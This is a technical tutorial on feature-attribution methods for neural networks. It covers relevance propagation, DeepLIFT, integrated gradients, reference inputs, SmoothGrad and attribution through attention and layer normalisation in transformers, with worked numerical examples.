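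The player chooses an input with probability proportional to the size of its contribution. From our example unit, a move through a positive contribution goes to positions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. Each positive step multiplies the route's weight by $\alpha$, and each negative step by $\beta$. To get a pixel's relevance, we take the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, subtract the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn, and multiply the result by the score.

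The paper proves that this gives exactly the alpha-beta rule in ReLU networks. Deep Taylor decomposition had justified the rule only in the case that uses positive contributions alone. A related game gives the gradient. The constant $\varepsilon$ acts as an extra option to leave the game, which is most attractive where the contributions are small.

The paper also uses the game to look again at the randomisation test. Instead of comparing heatmaps, it compares the probabilities $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ that two networks give to each route $\zeta$, using the Hellinger distance

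$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the networks have no routes in common. It rose almost to the level expected for random networks as soon as the first layer was randomised, while the heatmaps changed much less. On a vision transformer, maps made with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after all the weights were randomised, the highest of any method tested.

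The paper takes this to mean that the backward calculation does depend on the weights, and that the information is lost when we add up the routes at each pixel. It accepts that the heatmaps still fail, and a person looking at one sees only the pixels. The large distance is less surprising than it sounds, because every complete route passes through the upper layers. Randomising those layers therefore changes the route probabilities even if the lower part of every route stays the same.

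The game also leads to new rules. One of them raises each contribution to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a temperature, before computing the probabilities. At $\tau = 0.5$, our example's probabilities of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5 become 0.04, 0.35 and 0.62, so more relevance follows the strongest route.

With settings chosen by search, these rules placed more of the attribution inside object outlines than the other methods did. They scored 0.685 on VGG-16, compared with 0.613 for the epsilon rule, and 0.719 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.711 for the gamma rule. The older rules did better on both networks in a test that changed the pixels each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the network. According to the paper, sharper routing can remove evidence outside the object that the network actually used.

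## When the gradient is zero or noisy: comparison with a reference input

Gradient times input gives an input no credit for switching off a ReLU unit, even if that is how the input affected the score. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this with a network of one hidden unit, which we can write as

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 2), \qquad \text{output} = 0.1 + 0.2\,y.$$

At (0, 0), the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 0.5. At (−1, −1), the pre-activation is −1, so the unit is off and the output is 0.1. Both derivatives are zero there, so a gradient map would be blank, even though changing both inputs from 0 to −1 lowered the output by 0.4. This is called saturation. The function is flat at that point, so small changes to the inputs don't show how the output reached its current value.

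Removing one input at a time can miss the same effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we set either input to 0. Similarly, if a network could recognise a dog from either ear alone, covering one ear at a time would not change the output, and we might wrongly conclude that neither ear mattered.

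The remedy is to choose a reference input, such as (0, 0) above, and explain the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the reference.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in both papers, runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two.

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Change |
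|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Activation $y$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The method then works backwards with multipliers. If a change $\Delta x$ in one unit accounts for an amount $C$ of the change in another, its multiplier is $C/\Delta x$. A multiplier is like a derivative, but for a large step instead of a tiny one. Multipliers combine by a chain rule,

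$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t},$$

so one backward pass finds them all. In a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. At a nonlinearity, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the activation by the change in the pre-activation.

Here the ReLU's multiplier is (−2)/(−3) = 2/3, although its derivative at the input is zero. The full multipliers are $1 \times 2/3 \times 0.2 = 0.133$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 2/3 \times 0.2 = 0.267$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the change of −1 gives contributions of −0.133 and −0.267, which sum to −0.4. The biases have zero contribution because they are the same in both runs. In the example with the two ears, each input has a contribution of 0.5.

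DeepLIFT also removes some of the jumps in gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit with weight 1 and bias −10. At $x = 9.99$ its activation is 0. At $x = 10.01$ its activation is 0.01, but gradient times input gives 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives $x$ a contribution of 0.01.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use ordinary gradients instead, but average them along a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

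$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the saturated unit, the line runs through the points $(-\alpha, -\alpha)$, where the pre-activation is $2 - 3\alpha$. The unit is on for the first two thirds of the line, with a gradient of (0.2, 0.4), and off for the last third, with a gradient of (0, 0). The average gradient is (0.133, 0.267). Multiplying it by the change of −1 in each input gives −0.133 and −0.267, the same values as DeepLIFT.

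The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, because summing a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points, so the total is approximate. With five equally spaced points that include the input, three fall where our unit is on, and the total is −0.36 instead of −0.4. With 20 points, it is −0.39. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error below 5%, and used up to 1,000 for a very nonlinear translation system. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it isn't close to $f(x) - f(x')$.

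For the two-input network $y = 3h_1 + 4h_2 - h_3$, gradient times input gave (6, −4) at (2, 1). Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) gives (2, −2). The scores differ because $h_2$ is on for the first half of the line from the reference to the input. Increasing $x_1$ helps switch $h_2$ off, which lowers the score of $x_1$ from 6 to 2. The new scores correctly add up to 0, since the output is 1 at both ends of the line. But they still don't predict that removing $x_1$ alone raises the output.

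### Where the two methods differ

In a network with one hidden layer, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients always agree. Each hidden pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the reference to the input, so the average slope of its nonlinearity is the ratio that DeepLIFT uses. In a ReLU network without biases, the two methods also agree at any depth if the reference is zero. The same units then stay on along the line, and both methods reduce to gradient times input.

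In deeper networks with biases, as Ancona and colleagues explain, DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. An average of products generally differs from a product of averages. Sundararajan and colleagues show the consequence with two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

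They give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), that output is 1, and with a reference of (0, 0) the attributions are as follows.

| Method | $f$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $g$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In $g$, the inner ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3 and the outer one a multiplier of 1, so $x_1$ gets $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. In $f$, the inner multiplier is 1 and the outer one is 1/2, so $x_1$ gets 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fundamental weakness, because training could produce either network by chance. Their objection is strong if we want to explain the function from pixels to score, but weaker if we want to know how a particular network computed the score, since $f$ and $g$ compute it through different hidden units.

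Products cause more serious trouble. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT did not give meaningful results in recurrent networks whose units multiply each other's activations. Their example is the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (3, 2) its value is 4, but if we average the slopes only at the ReLUs and use the ordinary gradient for the product, each input gets 4, for a total of 8. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products, which averages each factor's values at the reference and at the input. That rule gives each input 2, which adds up to the correct total, but integrated gradients divides the same total into 2.67 and 1.33.

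### The path from reference to input

A straight line is only one possible path from the reference to the input. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. Its average along the straight line is (1.5, 1). Multiplying this by the change in each input gives both inputs an attribution of 3.

Suppose we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 2 first. The product stays at zero because $x_2$ is still zero, so $x_1$ gets no credit. When we then raise $x_2$ to 3, the product rises to 6, and $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all 6. Each path gives the correct total, but how the total is divided between the inputs depends on the path.

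Another option is to change one input at a time and average each input's effect on the output over all possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. For the product it again gives 3 and 3, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), where the output is 1. Along the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients assigns it the full 1. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because whichever input changes last raises the minimum. They call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

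DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule takes the second view at each nonlinearity. It groups the positive and negative changes in the pre-activation, $\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta z^-$, and averages the two orders in which they could happen. If $z^0$ is the pre-activation at the reference and $g$ is the nonlinearity, the positive group gets

$$\tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

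and the negative group gets the rest. A network can compute the minimum as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 3), the changes in the pre-activation are +1 and −3. The positive group gets 0.5 and the negative group gets −0.5, so after the subtraction each input ends up with 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues needed this kind of sharing when they trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing two short patterns together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave no positive credit to a strong match for one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. They preferred Rescale in the convolutional layers, because a unit that doesn't fire may have received only noise, and RevealCancel can give credit to the separate parts of that noise.

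### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that we can't easily judge attribution methods by experiment, because a strange map may reflect odd behavior in the network rather than a flaw in the method. They therefore start from axioms that any method should satisfy.

Completeness is one requirement for an attribution method. Another is implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Finally, an input that the function does not depend on should receive zero attribution. A 2004 theorem by Friedman, about dividing the costs of a joint project among its users, implies that the only methods meeting all four requirements are those that integrate gradients along a path or average the results over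 several paths.

To choose among single paths, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement. If swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, and the two inputs have equal values both in the reference and in the photograph, they should get equal credit. Only the straight line always satisfies this. Averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, can satisfy it too, so the reason to prefer integrated gradients is partly that it takes less computation. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which pixels can be changed one at a time, and for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

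Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the theory with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a certain class of methods. The straight-line path can therefore be justified, but only to someone who accepts one of these sets.

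Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between hidden layers, proposes a different extra axiom. If we rotate a layer's coordinates so that its activations lie along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit. A straight path from zero satisfies the axiom because it never leaves that axis. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), a path that changes $x_1$ first gives about −1.15 to the direction perpendicular to the input, even though the input has no component in that direction. The axiom suits layers in which no direction is special. It is less convincing for pixels, or for ReLU layers, where the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

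A reader commenting on the same post questions completeness itself and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the reference. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the map explains the photograph, because with a black reference, many of the averaged gradients come from very dark copies of the photograph, on which the network may behave differently.

Completeness also fails to determine how inputs should share a joint effect. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, separate the effects of single inputs from those that need several inputs together. Their example is a score for "study room",

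$$3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. Removing the book lowers the score from 5 to 0, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. If we used these drops as scores, they would add up to 9, because each object would get credit for the whole joint effect. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give the book 3.67 and the other objects 0.67 each. Deng and colleagues require a method to divide a joint effect completely among the inputs that take part in it. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all meet this requirement, yet they can still choose different shares.

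### Choosing the reference

None of these axioms determines the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually has a score near zero. They warn that a low score isn't enough. An almost invisible change can give a photograph of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant", and if that photograph were the reference, traces of the microscope could appear in the map.

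With a black reference, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero when the pixel and its reference value are the same. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for maps that multiply by the pixel values. If black is zero, these maps can't highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly.

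Suppose a score is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the ball. In the photograph, the background's brightness is 1 and the ball's is 0, so the score is 1.

| Reference | Score at the reference | Credit to background | Credit to ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three references show an empty scene and have a score of zero, so we can't use the advice above to choose between them. The network responds to contrast, and we create that contrast differently from each reference. We brighten the background if we start from black and darken the ball if we start from white.

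Sarpong and Commey list other reference inputs, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the photograph. A blurred copy keeps the overall colours and removes fine detail, so a map based on it can show the role of edges and texture. But the middle of a large, even patch looks the same before and after blurring, so it gets no credit. An average image has the same weakness wherever the photograph matches it.

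Expected Gradients, which Deng and colleagues describe, averages integrated gradients over several references. A pixel is then less likely to get zero attribution just because it matches one reference. If the references are other photographs, however, the points along each line are blends of two images, and the training data may not have included anything similar.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used black, the background colour. For DNA they used the usual frequency of each letter, or averaged results over shuffled versions of the sequence, which keep its letters but break up its patterns. This is good advice for images too. To learn why a unit fired on this dog and not on an empty lawn, we would want a reference that shows the same lawn without the dog.

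For hidden layers, Apollo Research considers zero and the average activation as reference values, and finds neither fully satisfactory. Feeding one layer's averages forward doesn't generally produce the next layer's averages. If a unit's pre-activation is −1 on one photograph and 1 on another, the average pre-activation is 0, and a ReLU maps that to 0. But the unit's activations are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. DeepLIFT avoids this mismatch by running one reference input through the whole network and using the resulting activations as the reference values.

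### The constant-shift test

The earlier experiment with two encodings of handwritten digits also involves the reference. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. A second network received the same digits with a constant $m$ added to every pixel. To cancel the shift, the researchers replaced each first-layer bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, where $w$ is the unit's weight vector.

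With $m = -1$, black goes from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gave different maps for the two networks, as gradient times input did. With the darkest pixel value as the reference, the maps were identical. The zero-reference maps differ because zero is a black picture in the first encoding and a white picture in the second. In the ball example, all the credit goes to the background with the first encoding and moves to the ball with the second.

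A shift that varies across the image caused more trouble. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* added a faint checkerboard to every digit, adjusted the biases, and found the checkerboard in maps made with either reference. The researchers then chose a shift that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat. To get a desired map $\hat s$ for one digit, they calculated

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f / \partial x} - x,$$

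dividing pixel by pixel, and limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from integrated gradients. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from the covariance of the data and so adjusts to the shift.

Integrated gradients can resist every one of these shifts if we move the reference as well. The original reference $x'$ becomes $x' + m$, and

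$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'.$$

The second network has the same gradients along the shifted line as the first has along the original line, so the maps are identical. The uniform dark reference failed with the checkerboard because an empty image is a checkerboard in the new encoding. According to the paper, undoing the shift before attribution would have worked for many of the methods, but this only deals with one case at a time.

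The test is therefore good evidence against using zero as a reference just because it is zero. It is weaker evidence against integrated gradients, because the two maps compare the digit with different pictures. The practical risk remains for anyone who receives a network without knowing how its inputs were prepared. A cat on a map of a digit is easy to spot, but according to the paper, a similar fault in a map for sound or text might not be.

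### Shattered gradients

A reference input helps when the gradient is zero, but gradients in deep ReLU networks can also change erratically from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 for untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost no use for predicting the gradient at the next.

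They explain this by counting active paths through the network. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then only half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other. This happens again at every layer, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections preserve much more of it. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, batch normalisation and inner layers scaled down to a tenth, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7.

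These results concern random weights and pairs of inputs that share only a quarter of their active units. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem, and they studied how networks learn, not heatmaps. Smilkov and colleagues provide some evidence from a trained network. They gradually increased the noise in a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice, and tracked one pixel's derivatives. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version correctly. We can't judge from one pixel how common this is, but the result shows that a map can be noisy for reasons other than saturation or a poor reference.

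### What SmoothGrad repairs

Smilkov and colleagues' method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the gradient maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

As the number of samples grows, the averaged gradient approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, whose value at each image is the average score over noisy copies of that image. Averaging $n$ samples divides independent fluctuations by $\sqrt{n}$, so 50 samples reduce them by a factor of about seven, and halving them again would take 200 samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 samples and got the best maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

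The SmoothGrad paper compares maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on an even background. The paper conjectures that the method works because the gradient fluctuates rapidly, but concedes that noise may simply affect some textures more than others. It also allows that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case SmoothGrad would hide part of the explanation.

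Averaging does little to fix saturation. The unit at the start of this section has a pre-activation of −1 at (−1, −1). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each input switches it on in only about one sample in 700, so 50 samples would most likely all give a gradient of zero. More noise would switch the unit on more often, but the average would then describe images less like the photograph. We can apply SmoothGrad to integrated gradients to deal with both saturation and noise, but we still have to choose a reference. In the constant-shift test, SmoothGrad maps passed or failed exactly as the underlying method did.

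The added noise can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range. For a black pixel, half of the samples are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting disturbance inherent noise and reports that it makes up as much as 12.6% of SmoothGrad's maps in a simple experiment. Drawing more samples doesn't remove it, because the same share will fall outside the range.

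## Attention and normalisation in transformers

A ReLU network uses the same weights for every image, and the image determines only which units are on. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to the score, apart from the biases. Transformers also contain attention and layer normalisation, which multiply activations by numbers that vary smoothly with the image. With these layers, the sum of the products can be far from the score or even have the opposite sign.

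### Patches, attention and layer normalisation

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each of the 196 patches by a token. A patch therefore corresponds to a position in a convolutional network, and each entry of its token corresponds to a channel.

A convolutional filter always gives the same weight to the cell on its left. Attention computes new weights for every photograph. For each token $j$, it takes a weighted average of all the tokens $x_i$:

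$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{q_{i'j}}}.$$

The matching score $q_{ij}$ comes from the dot product of a query vector computed from token $j$ and a key vector computed from token $i$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In practice, the network uses these weights to average a third vector computed from each token, the value. Each layer has several attention heads with their own queries, keys and values.

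Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $m$ of a token's entries and divides by their spread:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A token with the entries (3, 1) has mean 2 and spread 1, so the result is (1, −1). Layer normalisation computes the spread from the token itself, whereas batch normalisation divides by a constant from training.

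### Why the products stop adding up

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving 2. The derivative with respect to the weight is 4, so the weight gets a credit of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The derivative with respect to the value is 0.5, so the value gets a credit of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The two credits add up to 4, which is twice the product.

In a real attention head, the weights come from a softmax, which changes the size of the error. For example, if two patches have scores of 1.10 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares the case where only the first patch has a nonzero value with the case where only the second does.

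| Values of the two patches | Output | Credit to values | Credit to query and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.65 | −0.65 |

In the second row the output is positive and the total is negative. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) assume for simplicity that scores and tokens both average zero, and derive that the gap is twice the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens, multiplied by the gradient from above. They expect this covariance to be nonzero in most cases, because the network computes the scores from the tokens.

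Normalisation causes the opposite problem. With two entries and a negligible $\epsilon$, the first output is 1 whenever the first entry is larger, so its gradient at (3, 1) is zero and neither entry gets any credit. With more entries the gradient is no longer zero, but the products of each entry and the corresponding gradient component still sum to zero, because multiplying all the entries by the same positive number doesn't change the output. For (5, 3, 1), the first output is 1.22 and the products are 0.51, −0.61 and 0.10.

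With $\epsilon$ included, the formula that Ali and colleagues derive leaves the inputs with only this fraction of the outputs' relevance:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}.$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance passes through the normalisation layer. Skip connections carry relevance around most normalisation layers, but none bypasses the final one in ViT-B/16, just before the classifier. The products just below that layer therefore add up to almost zero, whatever the logit is.

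Ali and colleagues also compared the totals with the outputs of trained transformers. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the sum of gradient times input was almost anticorrelated with the network's output score.

### Freezing the weights and the spread

Their repair is to treat the attention weights and the spread as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and the proportional rule applies to it. In the example with values of 4 and 0, the first patch gets 3 and the second gets 0, which add up to the output. For the normalisation of (3, 1), holding the spread at 1 gives

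$$y_1 = \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1.$$

A programmer only has to block the gradient at these two places and then run gradient times input as usual.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes the same step for whole vision transformers. It writes each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a matrix that depends on the input and $B$ is a constant. The product rule splits the derivative into $L(X)$, which the paper calls the effective transformation, and a term that describes how $L(X)$ changes with the input. In the normalisation example, these two parts are 0.5 and −0.5, so the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero, while freezing keeps only the 0.5.

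Vision transformers usually use a smooth nonlinearity called GELU instead of a ReLU, and Wróbel and colleagues treat it the same way. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = 1$ this probability is 0.84, so the output is 0.84. The slope there is 1.08, so gradient times input would give 1.08, which is more than the unit's output. Holding the probability fixed when taking the gradient gives 0.84, which matches the output.

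With everything frozen, the network is again a linear map plus bias terms. The local linear map of a ReLU network correctly predicts the effect of every change that leaves the same units on, but the frozen map is only guaranteed to be correct at the photograph itself. For example, if we raise the first entry from 3 to 3.2, the frozen map predicts that $y_1$ will rise by 0.1, but $y_1$ actually stays at 1.

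Ali and colleagues tested each kind of freezing separately. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the real words in order of relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so a good ranking gives a high score. For molecules, they added atoms in the same way.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hateful tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
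|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention frozen | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation frozen | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from normalisation. Freezing attention on its own helps little, and on molecules it makes no real difference.

Freezing also removes the query and the keys from the explanation. The map shows what each patch contributed given the attention weights, but not why the weights had those values. If a collar in the photograph leads a head to attend to the dog's face, the map credits the face for what the head copied but doesn't credit the collar for directing attention there. In the example with values of 0 and 4, the first patch gets no credit, although it received three quarters of the attention and so kept the output at 1 instead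 of 4.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others published in 2024, tries to explain the attention weights as well. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules. When two quantities multiply, each gets half the relevance of the product. The half that belongs to an attention weight then passes through the softmax to the matching scores. If $R_{p_i}$ is the relevance of weight $p_i$, the matching score $q_i$ receives

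$$R_{q_i} = q_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_{i'} R_{p_{i'}}\Big).$$

This is then divided equally between the query and the key.

For the patches with values of 0 and 4, the output is 1, all of it from the second patch. These rules assign 0.5 each to that patch's value and its attention weight. The first matching score gets 1.10 × (0 − 0.75 × 0.5) = −0.41. The negative sign is correct because attending to the first patch lowered the output, which freezing can't show.

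The credits now add up to only 0.09. The rule comes from a Taylor expansion of the softmax, and the rest of the relevance stays with the expansion's constant term. You et al. describe the rules as conserving relevance, but that holds here only if we count this term. The credits also depend on the zero point of the matching scores. Raising both scores by 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged, but changes the first score's credit from −0.41 to −0.79 and the second's from 0 to 0.38.

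You et al. themselves object that equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. DeepLIFT has the same weakness when ReLUs are rearranged.

An experiment with two small networks trained on handwritten digits tested whether the order of matrix multiplication affects AttnLRP's maps. The networks used attention without softmax, shared their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical maps. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped in this way. The experiment therefore shows a fault in AttnLRP's rule, but not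 how much harm it does in ordinary transformers.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

You et al. then tested which treatment of attention better predicts the effect of removing one input. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on two sets of film reviews. They masked each word token in turn and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, which they called the leave-one-out score. For each review, they correlated these scores with each method's attributions, then averaged the correlations across reviews.

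The table also gives the results of a second test, which removed tokens cumulatively. Its score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and higher is better. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the values.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Cumulative removal, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Cumulative removal, IMDB |
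|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short SST reviews, freezing agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two are practically equal. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated words.

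They also replaced AttnLRP's treatment with freezing in only some layers. The gains were largest in the middle and later layers, and on SST the best single layers to change were around the sixth and the tenth. In early layers, AttnLRP's rule could be better. They attribute most of the error to the softmax rule, partly because it relies on a linear approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a token.

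Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. Both forms of relevance propagation beat it in the cumulative test, by a factor of two on IMDB. If two words have the same meaning, masking only one may change little because the other remains. Masking also produces sentences unlike those in the training data. The study shows that freezing predicts single removals at least as well as AttnLRP in one language model, but You and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures may behave differently.

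Evidence from images is similar. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that its best configuration for ViT-B/16 placed 0.711 of the attribution on the object with attention frozen, but 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention layers. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP's rules, and it measures where the attribution falls rather than how much those regions affect the score.

### Credit for position

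Attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so a transformer needs a separate signal for where each patch lies. Many networks add a position vector $P_i$ to the patch's own vector $E_i$ before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers ignore this signal. They divide the relevance of the sum in proportion to its parts:

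$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(P_i + E_i).$$

If an entry is the sum of 3 from the patch and 1 from its position, a relevance of 4 is split into 3 for the patch and 1 for the position. A map that shows only the patch's share leaves out the position's 1, so its total is too low.

Other transformers, including the Llama language models, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys when attention is frozen.

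They prove that their rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance. But their final map sums only the positive values over layers and entries, so its total can still differ from the score. They report clear improvements over AttnLRP on both text and images, and say the positional part alone sometimes outperformed standard methods. In their examples, it covered more of the object and looked less fragmented.

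For images, it isn't obvious that the heatmap should include the credit assigned to position vectors. A learned position vector is the same for every photograph, like a bias, so its credit can't reflect what the patch contains. That credit does show that the network used the patch's location, which matters if the class depends on how things are arranged.

Position and content can also be hard to separate. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied relevance propagation to language models that represent a cell as a list of genes, ordered from most to least active. Relevance was concentrated at the start of the list. The maps can't show whether the models favoured early positions or the most active genes were simply the most informative.

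### DAVE on vision transformers

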